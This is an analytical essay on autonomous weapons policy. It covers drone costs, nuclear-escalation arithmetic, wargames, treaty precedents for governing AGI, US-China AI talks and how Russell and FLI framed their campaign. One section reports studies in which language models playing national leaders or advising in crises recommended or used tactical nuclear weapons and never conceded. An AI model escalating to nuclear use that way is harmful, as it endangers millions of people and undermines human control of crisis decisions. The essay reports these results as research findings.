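### Drone warfare since 2020

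In 2020 Bogosian took some comfort that nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public, three years after FLI's film *Slaughterbots* had dramatised them. But in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. The specifications of at least 14 suggested that they could track or attack individual people autonomously, though manufacturers are often vague about what their software does.

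Russia and Ukraine now build small explosive drones in enormous numbers, typically for several hundred dollars each. Many fail to reach their targets because of jamming, faults or bad weather. If a drone costs $500 and one in five kills somebody, Aguirre's formula gives:

$500 ÷ 0.2 × 2 = $5,000 per death

That is more than 12 times Aguirre's estimate. At that price, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $500 million, which a medium-sized state could still afford.

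In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to several Russian airfields and released them within a short time. The raid shows that attackers can overcome two obstacles to delivering drones, distance and the need for multiple launch points. But a state agency needed about 18 months to prepare it, and it used far fewer than 200,000 drones. The targets were also parked aircraft, whereas people can run indoors.

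The closest real case to Aguirre's scenario is around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, where Russian pilots have hunted civilians with small drones. They have killed well over a hundred people and made ordinary errands dangerous, so residents have stayed inside and hung nets over roads. This fits Bogosian's account of how people adapt, and also Aguirre's point about what people lose by living that way. The killing has been slow, partly because a pilot has to fly each drone. There is no public record of an autonomous swarm killing thousands of civilians.

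The danger of autonomous weapons depends mainly on how much labour killing requires. In 2017, a commenter worried about cheap killer drones, and Bogosian replied that a bullet already costs only a quarter of a dollar. The commenter answered that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is the labour.

If each flight took half an hour, 1,000 pilots would need 100 hours of continuous flying to use 200,000 remote-controlled drones. A city's residents could take shelter, and its defenders could start jamming, well before the attack was over. Remote control therefore makes murder easier, but one person still couldn't carry out an attack this large unless an AI did the piloting.

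### How small a rise in nuclear risk would matter?

Aguirre's escalation argument starts from a benefit of autonomy. Imagine a war in which N soldiers would die, with a probability Pn that it leads to a nuclear exchange killing M people. If machines replace the soldiers, N people survive, but the probability of a nuclear exchange may change to Py. Expected deaths are:

With soldiers: N + Pn × M

With autonomous weapons: Py × M

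If d is the change in probability, Py − Pn, then subtracting the first line from the second gives d × M − N. Autonomy therefore increases deaths on average when d × M is greater than N.

If autonomy saves 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, the break-even value of d is:

50,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 0.0000125

If autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.00125 percentage points, or 1 in 80,000, they cause more deaths than they prevent.

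Aguirre's post gives the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from his premises. This expression is positive whenever d is positive, so it implies that no number of saved soldiers could justify even the smallest extra risk. If d is one in a million, the correct formula gives 4,000 expected deaths from nuclear war against 50,000 soldiers saved, a net gain of 46,000 lives, while Aguirre's gives a net loss of about 4,000. The error hardly affects his conclusion, though, because the correct threshold for d is so low.

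Bogosian wrote that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation prevented a quarter of these deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He accepted that a 10% relative increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but considered 10% too pessimistic. However, a far smaller increase would also outweigh the benefit. If a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people and the chance of one over the period is 10%, which is about the middle of the estimates under discussion, then raising that chance to just 10.016% would add about 650,000 expected deaths, offsetting all the lives saved.

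Nobody can measure a probability that finely. Unless d is close to zero, the soldiers' lives barely affect the result of the calculation, which depends almost entirely on whether d is positive or negative. If autonomous weapons make nuclear war slightly less likely, the same calculation is a strong argument for them.

### Lost machines and lost soldiers

Bogosian had already given a reason in 2017 to think that d could be negative. A government can accept money or an apology more easily for a destroyed machine than for dead soldiers. Clashes between machines should therefore carry "less political sting" and leave more room for a peaceful settlement.

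Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this idea on 28 people with military experience. He divided them into seven teams, each acting as a US planning cell, and gave them 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two invented countries. One of these, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

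All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Seven teams is still a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg uses the games mainly to see how officers reason. He supported them with a survey experiment on military officers.

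Real crises have sometimes followed the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

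This evidence has limits. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones. His players planned for American forces, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would react.

More importantly, he studied what happens when one side destroys the other's machine, whereas the frightening scenario is an autonomous weapon attacking a crewed ship by mistake and killing sailors. These games provide no evidence that the sailors' government would be forgiving because a computer made the mistake.

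### Battles at machine speed

A commenter on Bogosian's 2017 post compared the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped push prices down by around 10% within minutes. Prices recovered in less than an hour. The commenter imagined autonomous weapons starting a war between the US and China because of an error, then stopping just as suddenly after 100 million people had died.

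Bogosian replied that this would require automating command up to the level of a whole theatre of war, which he did not expect soon. He argued that armies automate slowly, noting that destroyers still needed 250 sailors, compared with 350 at the end of the Second World War. Ukraine has since shown that an army under pressure can change its weapons within a few years. But Bogosian's main point still partly holds, because drones that hunt tanks in one valley cannot launch missiles at a city. A flash war would happen only if commanders connected many systems or responded rashly to the first clash.

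RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame on the problem for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. They used these settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate.

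FLI's *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021) quotes this result as evidence that autonomous weapons could cause rapid, accidental escalation. The result supports the claim that this could happen, but one exploratory game can't show how often it would. How machines behave in a wargame also depends on what its designers assume about machines that mostly don't exist yet.

RAND also found that uncrewed weapons may deter an enemy less than crewed ones, a danger that remote-controlled weapons would share with autonomous ones. Some of Lin-Greenberg's players likewise preferred a crewed bomber to an uncrewed version because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times. The lack of a crew makes a lost drone easy to forgive, but it may also tempt a rival to shoot the drone down or try other provocations.

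The danger also depends on the kind of weapon. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that the effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A drone that attacks trucks barely affects this ability, but autonomous vessels that could find and follow missile submarines would threaten it directly. A government afraid of losing its submarines might be more willing to fire first. Israel Aerospace Industries already makes an uncrewed submarine for anti-submarine warfare, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues say can operate for two to four weeks. Remote control is a poor substitute for autonomy in such vessels because radio works badly underwater.

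### What language models advise

The newest simulations of escalation use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. These simulations test the advice or decisions a model produces in a crisis, not how weapons behave.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended using them in less than 2%.

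The answers were also inconsistent, matching across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers.

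Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, got much more alarming results by having three models play national leaders against each other in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents had made its chosen move more extreme. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

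Part of the gap between the two studies arises because one counts nuclear use per turn and the other per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of games of that length. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's set-up, in which the opponent hit back and, in 12 of the games, the losing side could not recover after a deadline.

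Small changes in the set-up can greatly change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of scripted escalation and varied only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These experiments are a good reason not to let a language model guide decisions in a nuclear crisis. They provide little support for banning autonomous weapons and none for banning remote-controlled ones, because neither ban would stop a general from asking a language model for advice.

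### Does saving soldiers make war too cheap?

Sparrow worried in 2009 that leaders go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe, a concern that applies to both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem with removing people from the battlefield. A strong country could invade a weak one with fewer deaths among its own soldiers, and therefore less opposition at home. Two strong countries might start small clashes that later grow. Better technology would not help, because the more capable the machines become, the fewer soldiers a government has to risk. More frequent wars could raise total deaths even if each war killed fewer people. Countries without such weapons might also turn to terrorism, since they could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops.

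Bogosian, a former soldier, found this reasoning "a little bit gross" because it treats soldiers' deaths as a useful way to restrain politicians and would seem to count against body armour and medics too. He still modelled it. Assuming that half of the people killed in wars are civilians, he calculated that robots would increase total deaths only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought robots could either raise or lower the death toll. They looked worse to him in foreign interventions, which a government can easily stay out of, than in wars of national defence.

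Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he expects conflicts that are more frequent but generally less intense. Drones could therefore raise or lower the expected number of major wars. As an invented example, if ten crises with crewed forces each have a 1% chance of becoming a major war, the expected number is 0.1. If drones double the number of crises but cut the chance to 0.4% each, the expected number falls to 0.08. If they cut the chance only to 0.6%, it rises to 0.12.

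Bogosian also pointed out that a ban on autonomous weapons would not solve this problem, because a government could protect its soldiers just as well with remote-controlled vehicles. That is true as long as the vehicles work. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to simulate battles between company-sized American and Russian forces, with jamming among the countermeasures. Remotely operated combat vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both autonomous and crewed ones, and players often used them as bait. An army that relies only on remote control may therefore still have to send soldiers against an enemy with good jammers. Jamming is becoming less of a limit on remote control, however, as some drones in Ukraine avoid it by trailing a fibre-optic cable back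 to the pilot.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider a complete ban on autonomous weapons increasingly unrealistic. They would like an international ban on weapons that decide to kill without direct human involvement at the moment of firing, but their first recommendation is that armies should not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. They also prefer teams of people and machines to remote warfare. A rule requiring human presence would restrict a force of drones piloted from another continent, which most proposed treaties would leave alone, but would allow some autonomous drones to fight alongside infantry.

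## Would a weapons treaty help or hinder agreements on advanced AI?

A treaty on autonomous weapons could be worth having even if the weapons were only a modest danger. Aguirre also argued that governments will probably need to agree on limits for AGI, and that doing so will require methods and institutions that take time and groundwork to develop. He saw autonomous weapons as the best opportunity to start that work. Jones likewise called the weapons an early test of whether countries can coordinate on AI.

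The argument that a weapons treaty would give governments practice for agreements on advanced AI applies to autonomous weapons but hardly to remote-controlled ones. Governments would be practising how to decide which choices people may hand over to machines, and a remote-controlled weapon leaves the choice to its pilot. A treaty that also banned piloted drones would be harder to agree on, so it would be a poor one to start with.

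### What governments would be practising

Aguirre thought the problems of autonomous weapons and AGI had a surprising amount in common. Countries that fear coming second in a race to develop either one may neglect safety. Armies will certainly want autonomous weapons and may want AGI, and developers of both have reasons for secrecy. People may be unable to predict or control what either technology does, and may disagree about who is responsible for it. Early versions of both are dangerous because they make mistakes, and later versions because they are so capable.

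He argued that a country can lose an arms race by falling behind or by taking part in one that makes everyone less safe. Rivals that avoided such a race in autonomous weapons would have an example of restraint that served all of them. Jones argued that if countries cannot avoid this race, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they would avoid a reckless one towards AGI.

Aguirre also thought a treaty on these weapons would be the easiest first agreement for military powers to reach. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them, and so did much of the public. A 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries found that 61% of people opposed using autonomous weapons and 22% supported it, though Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll. Few companies were making money from the weapons a treaty might ban.

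Bogosian doubted that this would last. He expected defence companies and worries about national security to become powerful obstacles, and thought agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. The war in Ukraine and the growth of companies such as Anduril have largely proved him right. The argument for an easy first agreement was therefore stronger in 2020 than it is now.

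The technical parallel is also doubtful. Aguirre suggested studying how to make an AI system predictable to its owner without making it easy for an enemy to exploit, which is already a problem for autonomous weapons. A commenter replied that computer security already offers an answer, which is to build systems whose behaviour people understand. The commenter added that anyone who has to align an AGI while fighting an adversary has probably already lost.

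### Objections from people who also fear AGI

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who both work on LessWrong, worried that a weapons treaty could make later agreements on AGI harder. Pace thought there was a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services. He did not see treaties about warfare as an obvious way to govern such work.

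Aguirre agreed that weapons treaties would matter less in that case, and that bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards, would matter more. But nobody knew where AGI would come from, so he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. Pace's scenario looks more likely now, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the most capable systems and sell them mainly to businesses and the public. However, governments have also become more involved, partly because these systems are so good at hacking.

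Pace also worried about losing goodwill. If governments imposed a burdensome and pointless rule on military AI, he expected AI companies to anticipate more bad rules and resist them all. He also doubted that the rule would work, because a person who presses "confirm" without understanding the machine's choice adds little protection. He wanted a workable proposal before any campaign began. Aguirre saw no reason to think that each treaty used up part of a fixed supply of goodwill towards international agreements. He thought agreements create habits and institutions that make the next one easier, though he conceded that they might sometimes compete for political capital.

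Whether a weapons treaty would hinder agreements on advanced AI depends largely on whose goodwill its supporters might lose. The treaty would mainly bind armies and arms makers, and Amodei's call for caution about autonomous weapons suggests that at least one leading AI company would not resent it. But a government that had spent years fighting the treaty might well be less willing to discuss AGI with the people who had campaigned for it.

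Habryka objected more broadly that most new regulation did more harm than good, and that FLI had not shown that its treaty would be an exception. He compared FLI's writing to the environmental movement's, which he blamed for stifling the economy with rules. He also thought that viral films and strong rhetoric would damage the trust FLI would need when it asked for laws on AGI. On this view, a group that wants governments to listen to it about the most important rules should be very careful about which other rules it proposes.

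Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI does, and he thought groups with FLI's expertise would improve it. He also distinguished regulating an industry from an agreement between armies not to build something. He said the ban on biological weapons had left biotechnology companies healthy, and probably better off than if people had associated them with germ warfare. Habryka replied that treaties and domestic laws share many weaknesses. Both have to be simple and to work among people who don't trust each other.

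That reply is a serious problem for the rehearsal argument. A simple rule such as "a human must approve each attack" is easy to write into a treaty, but governments might copy it into an agreement on AGI, where having a human approve a much more capable system's decisions could be almost useless.

Bogosian objected that a ban on autonomous weapons would set the wrong example, because he thought AGI should be developed safely and responsibly rather than banned. He also argued that a weapons ban would deprive armies of a demanding setting for learning to build reliable AI. Aguirre replied that armies would still get plenty of practice with non-lethal machines and with defences against autonomous weapons. Courts and other institutions also have to decide which life-changing judgements to leave to people.

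American weapons programmes have not learned this kind of lesson very well, given how many still miss their cybersecurity assessments. But Bogosian makes a good point about the example. A prohibition is the useful precedent if governments need to halt AGI, and a set of standards is if they need to test it carefully. A two-tier treaty would give them some experience of both.

### Did earlier treaties lead to later ones?

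Aguirre preferred the comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also began as an attempt to do the easy part first. Governments had been discussing chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1968 Britain proposed a separate agreement on biological weapons, partly because armies had less use for them than for chemical ones. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The convention also committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons.

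Those negotiations produced the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, which created an international inspectorate, which the biological treaty still lacks. So an easier agreement did lead to a harder one, but it took 21 years. The end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s probably did more to bring about the 1993 convention than the earlier treaty did. If AGI is only a few years away, a precedent that works this slowly will not help.

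Jones described the biological treaty as beneficial even without a way to enforce it. This may be right, since most countries never built such weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A similar violation of an AGI agreement could be much worse, because one violator alone might cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

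Bogosian asked what anyone had learned from the Ottawa treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Aguirre considered that treaty the wrong comparison, but it is clearer evidence that one treaty can help produce another. Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated it outside the CCW in about a year. They used the same method to ban cluster munitions in 2008, and a similar coalition produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017.

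The United States, Russia and China joined none of these treaties, and several European countries have since left the landmine treaty. Willing countries therefore learned from the Ottawa method how to act without the great powers. That experience is of limited use for governing AGI, which American and Chinese companies are the most likely to build. A landmine-style ban on autonomous weapons could achieve its own aims and still do little to prepare countries for an agreement on AGI.

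The Cold War is a better test of whether the great powers learn from their own agreements. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the following year they failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles and bombers. They agreed to limit some of these weapons in 1972, when they had satellites that could count missile silos. The test ban was not enough to make the later agreement possible without a way to check compliance.

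Precedents can also last too long. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty argued that it had probably helped keep weapons out of space but had left companies unsure whether they could own what they mined on asteroids. A defender blamed later governments for failing to update the treaty. The critic replied that this failure was predictable, because repealing a rule is much harder than passing one. A definition of human control that diplomats write for the drones of the 2020s could likewise remain in force after it is outdated.

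### Inspectors can learn too much

Countries rarely agree to arm less, even though doing so could save them enormous sums. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat, is only part of the reason. A country can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also find out where its forces are weak.

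A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than this limit allows, no deal is possible, even if both sides would gain a lot from one.

Their mathematical model shows what determines the minimum. Ignoring the lower value that countries place on future gains, a country has no incentive to cheat in secret if:

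(p + q(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

p is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and q is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. G is how much better off a cheater is with the new weapons than after being punished for cheating, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

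Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal works as long as the other side would detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required detection rate rises to about 88%. Inspections that thorough might reveal too much for any army to accept.

Coe and Vaynman found this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to detect. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Only intrusive inspections would have convinced other countries that a limit was being kept, and Britain feared that these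 would expose how few supplies it had.

Secrecy helped cause a war in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign he was hiding weapons.

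In the 1980s, while negotiating a ban on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union partly solved the problem of checking compliance without exposing military secrets. An early American proposal would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but American officials realised that they could not accept such visits themselves, so the final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

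Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but their theory suggests that autonomous weapons may be a difficult place to start. Satellites cannot distinguish autonomous drones from remote-controlled ones with the same airframe. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and an enemy who knew how a drone recognises its targets could learn to fool it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further dilemma for governments, which want to limit military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. Farmers and delivery companies, for example, also use drone navigation software.

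Some limits on advanced AI might be easier to check than a ban on remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. The largest data centres take years to build, use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space, so, like battleships, they are hard to hide. But satellites can't show what the computers inside are doing, and developers may find ways to train powerful models with fewer computers. To enforce rules about the training itself, a government would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

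A weapons treaty would be very useful practice for an AI agreement if it produced a way to check software without exposing it, as the missile sensor did for hardware. A treaty without inspections, which Jones was willing to accept, would leave this problem unsolved. It might establish a norm against letting machines decide to kill, but it would not help anyone detect a rival secretly building an AGI.

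### Civilian AI rules leave armies out

Aguirre argued that ordinary AI governance could not provide the necessary practice, because its institutions avoid military questions to make agreement easier. This is largely accurate. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. When the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2025, it restricted both to non-military matters.

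The exclusions matter less if Pace is right about where AGI will come from, because a company that sells a powerful general-purpose model in Europe has to follow the AI Act's rules for such models even if an army also buys it. They would matter much more if a government took over an AGI project or ran its own in secret. Civilian regulators would have little experience of dealing with the military, and perhaps no legal authority over it.

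Governments also discuss military AI in other forums. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on using it responsibly. Dozens of countries have endorsed the declaration, but it is not binding and China has not joined. Jones suggested political declarations as one of several steps between a ban and no rules. Such declarations are easier to agree on than a treaty, but they give governments less practice at making binding commitments.

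### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build AGI, have started talking about AI without first agreeing on a weapons treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. In November that year, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

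Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described this agreement as "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. The administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. That alarm seems to have done more to revive the talks than the agreement on nuclear weapons did.

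In May, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. Analysts had named autonomous weapons as one of the two countries' shared concerns, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

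The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree which ones to share. Doing this would be more direct practice for governing AGI than a drone treaty. The agreement also gives some support to Bogosian's view that civilian AI would be an easier place to start. Aguirre had rejected that view because he thought agreements on civilian AI would have too little at stake.

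Weapons came up again in November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's aims included keeping human judgement in control, incident alerts and better testing of advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying after the meeting that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

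This is much weaker than a treaty. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) refers to keeping AI under human control, but not to weapons. Even Bessent's version would allow a general to order an attack and leave autonomous drones to choose every target, and it would not affect remote-controlled weapons.

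Still, the governments have extended much the same idea of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. This is some evidence that one agreement can provide the wording for another. But fear of advanced AI led the two sides to resume talks, and military AI was then one of the topics. Aguirre had expected the influence to run mostly in the other direction.

### What would count as evidence?

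The claim that a weapons agreement would set a precedent for agreements on advanced AI would gain support if negotiators on advanced AI reused parts of it, such as its inspection methods, staff or definition of human control. The claim would gain more support if the United States and China accepted limits on AGI that they had refused before the weapons agreement, and no new accident or change of leadership explained the shift. A change of leadership could explain it because political upheaval within a country can make arms control with its enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

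Several treaties among countries that build neither autonomous weapons nor AGI would be weak evidence that a weapons treaty helps agreements on AGI. An AGI agreement that merely followed a weapons treaty would also be weak evidence, since improved relations between countries could have produced both. Pace's worry would gain support if AI companies or governments cited a failed weapons rule as a reason to reject rules on AGI.

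Jones's claim that avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons is a necessary first step toward an agreement on AGI is easier to refute. The CCW has discussed these weapons since 2014 without producing a treaty. If the United States and China agree on binding and verifiable limits on AGI before it produces one, the claim is wrong.

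## How have AI safety advocates presented the case for limits?

The hope that a weapons treaty would prepare governments for AGI appeals mainly to people who already worry about AGI. When some of them addressed diplomats, soldiers and the public, they talked about arms races, terrorists and massacres, and rarely mentioned AI takeover. Several explicitly exempted remote-controlled weapons.

### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

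On 28 July 2015, AI researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a scientific conference. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argued that if one major power pushed ahead with these weapons, a global arms race would be almost inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare raw materials, so the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. They expected terrorists, dictators and warlords to obtain them after that.

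The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons. They feared that those who did build them might provoke a public backlash against AI that would limit its benefits.

The letter does not mention an AI that turns against people. Its definition of autonomous weapons excludes cruise missiles, and also remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. But its argument that autonomous weapons would be cheap applies to piloted drones too. They also need no rare materials, and since 2022 they have spread in Ukraine much as the signatories expected autonomous weapons to spread. Treating the two kinds of weapon differently requires another argument, which the signatories did not give.

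According to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, FLI had issued a separate letter about AI safety that January, and that letter did mention machines that might wipe out humanity. Keeping the subjects apart made it easier to recruit signatories who disagreed about the risk of extinction. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and the University of Montreal's Yoshua Bengio signed the weapons letter, although they had told the magazine's reporter that fears of an AI apocalypse were largely irrelevant and bad for the field. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning of such a catastrophe.

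Popular Science also reported that most critics of autonomous weapons "aren't afraid of a Terminator-style robot uprising" and mainly wanted people to keep making the decision to kill. This was a journalist's impression, not a survey, but it fits what the signatories wrote. According to an early copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), they included 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people.

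The two causes did share some funding. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million for research on AI safety, and FLI used $104,000 of it to support the political scientist Heather Roff's work on what meaningful human control of weapons should involve.

### Replacing Skynet with Slaughterbots

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, became the best-known scientist in the campaign. He is also one of the best-known academics warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. His 2022 account of the campaign keeps these two concerns almost entirely separate.

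Human Rights Watch recruited Russell in 2013 with a letter suggesting that robots might shoot children who were playing with toy guns. He came to think that this focus on accidents was a strategic mistake because it allowed American and British diplomats to reply that automation would make attacks more accurate. Russell objected that this reply assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. A weapon that halves the number of civilians killed per attack will still kill five times as many if people use it ten times as often.

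Russell decided to appeal to governments' self-interest. In 2015 he told diplomats at the CCW that a lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, five times as many as Aguirre's imagined attack would need. Because nobody has to supervise each one, they could all attack at once. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk much better than the Americans and British did. Russell attributed this to the American and British wish to stay militarily superior. He hoped the United States would remember that it had accepted a similar argument when President Nixon concluded that cheap biological weapons would ultimately make Americans less safe.

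Popular culture made this harder to explain. Russell told Crowder (2017) that a very senior Pentagon official had consulted his experts and assured Russell that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never claimed they would. He reasoned that if this official had misunderstood, probably everyone else had too, so he set out to make a film.

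The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for the film *Slaughterbots*, which premiered at a CCW meeting in November 2017. In the film, a company's chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and blows open a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students. The drones work as their users intend. FLI's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) claimed that the film had more than 70 million views. Russell was pleased to see images from it gradually replace Terminators in news stories.

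In the interview with Crowder, Russell also gave the argument missing from the 2015 letter. He thought that once machines decided whom to kill, an attacker could kill more people without needing more operators, just as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as necessary. He said that an attacker with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who would be more effective for the time being, and that only an attacker with tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous.

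This gave Russell a reason to leave remote-controlled weapons out, but it holds only if attackers depend on human pilots.

He also had a diplomatic reason. American officials did not want a treaty to affect their piloted drones, and they became upset when campaigners used the word "drones" for autonomous weapons. A campaign against both kinds of weapon would have increased their opposition.

The film did not end complaints that such weapons were science fiction. At the premiere, Russia's ambassador angrily told Russell that they could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Paul Scharre, who had helped design the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, wrote that the film "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. According to a summary of his article published by the think tank CNAS (2017), he thought the slick production hid several leaps of logic, including how easily terrorists obtain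 the drones.

### What Russell left out

Russell writes that "a conscious, malicious Skynet has never been a real problem". But a misaligned AI like the one in the AI Horizon essay doesn't have to be conscious or malicious to be dangerous.

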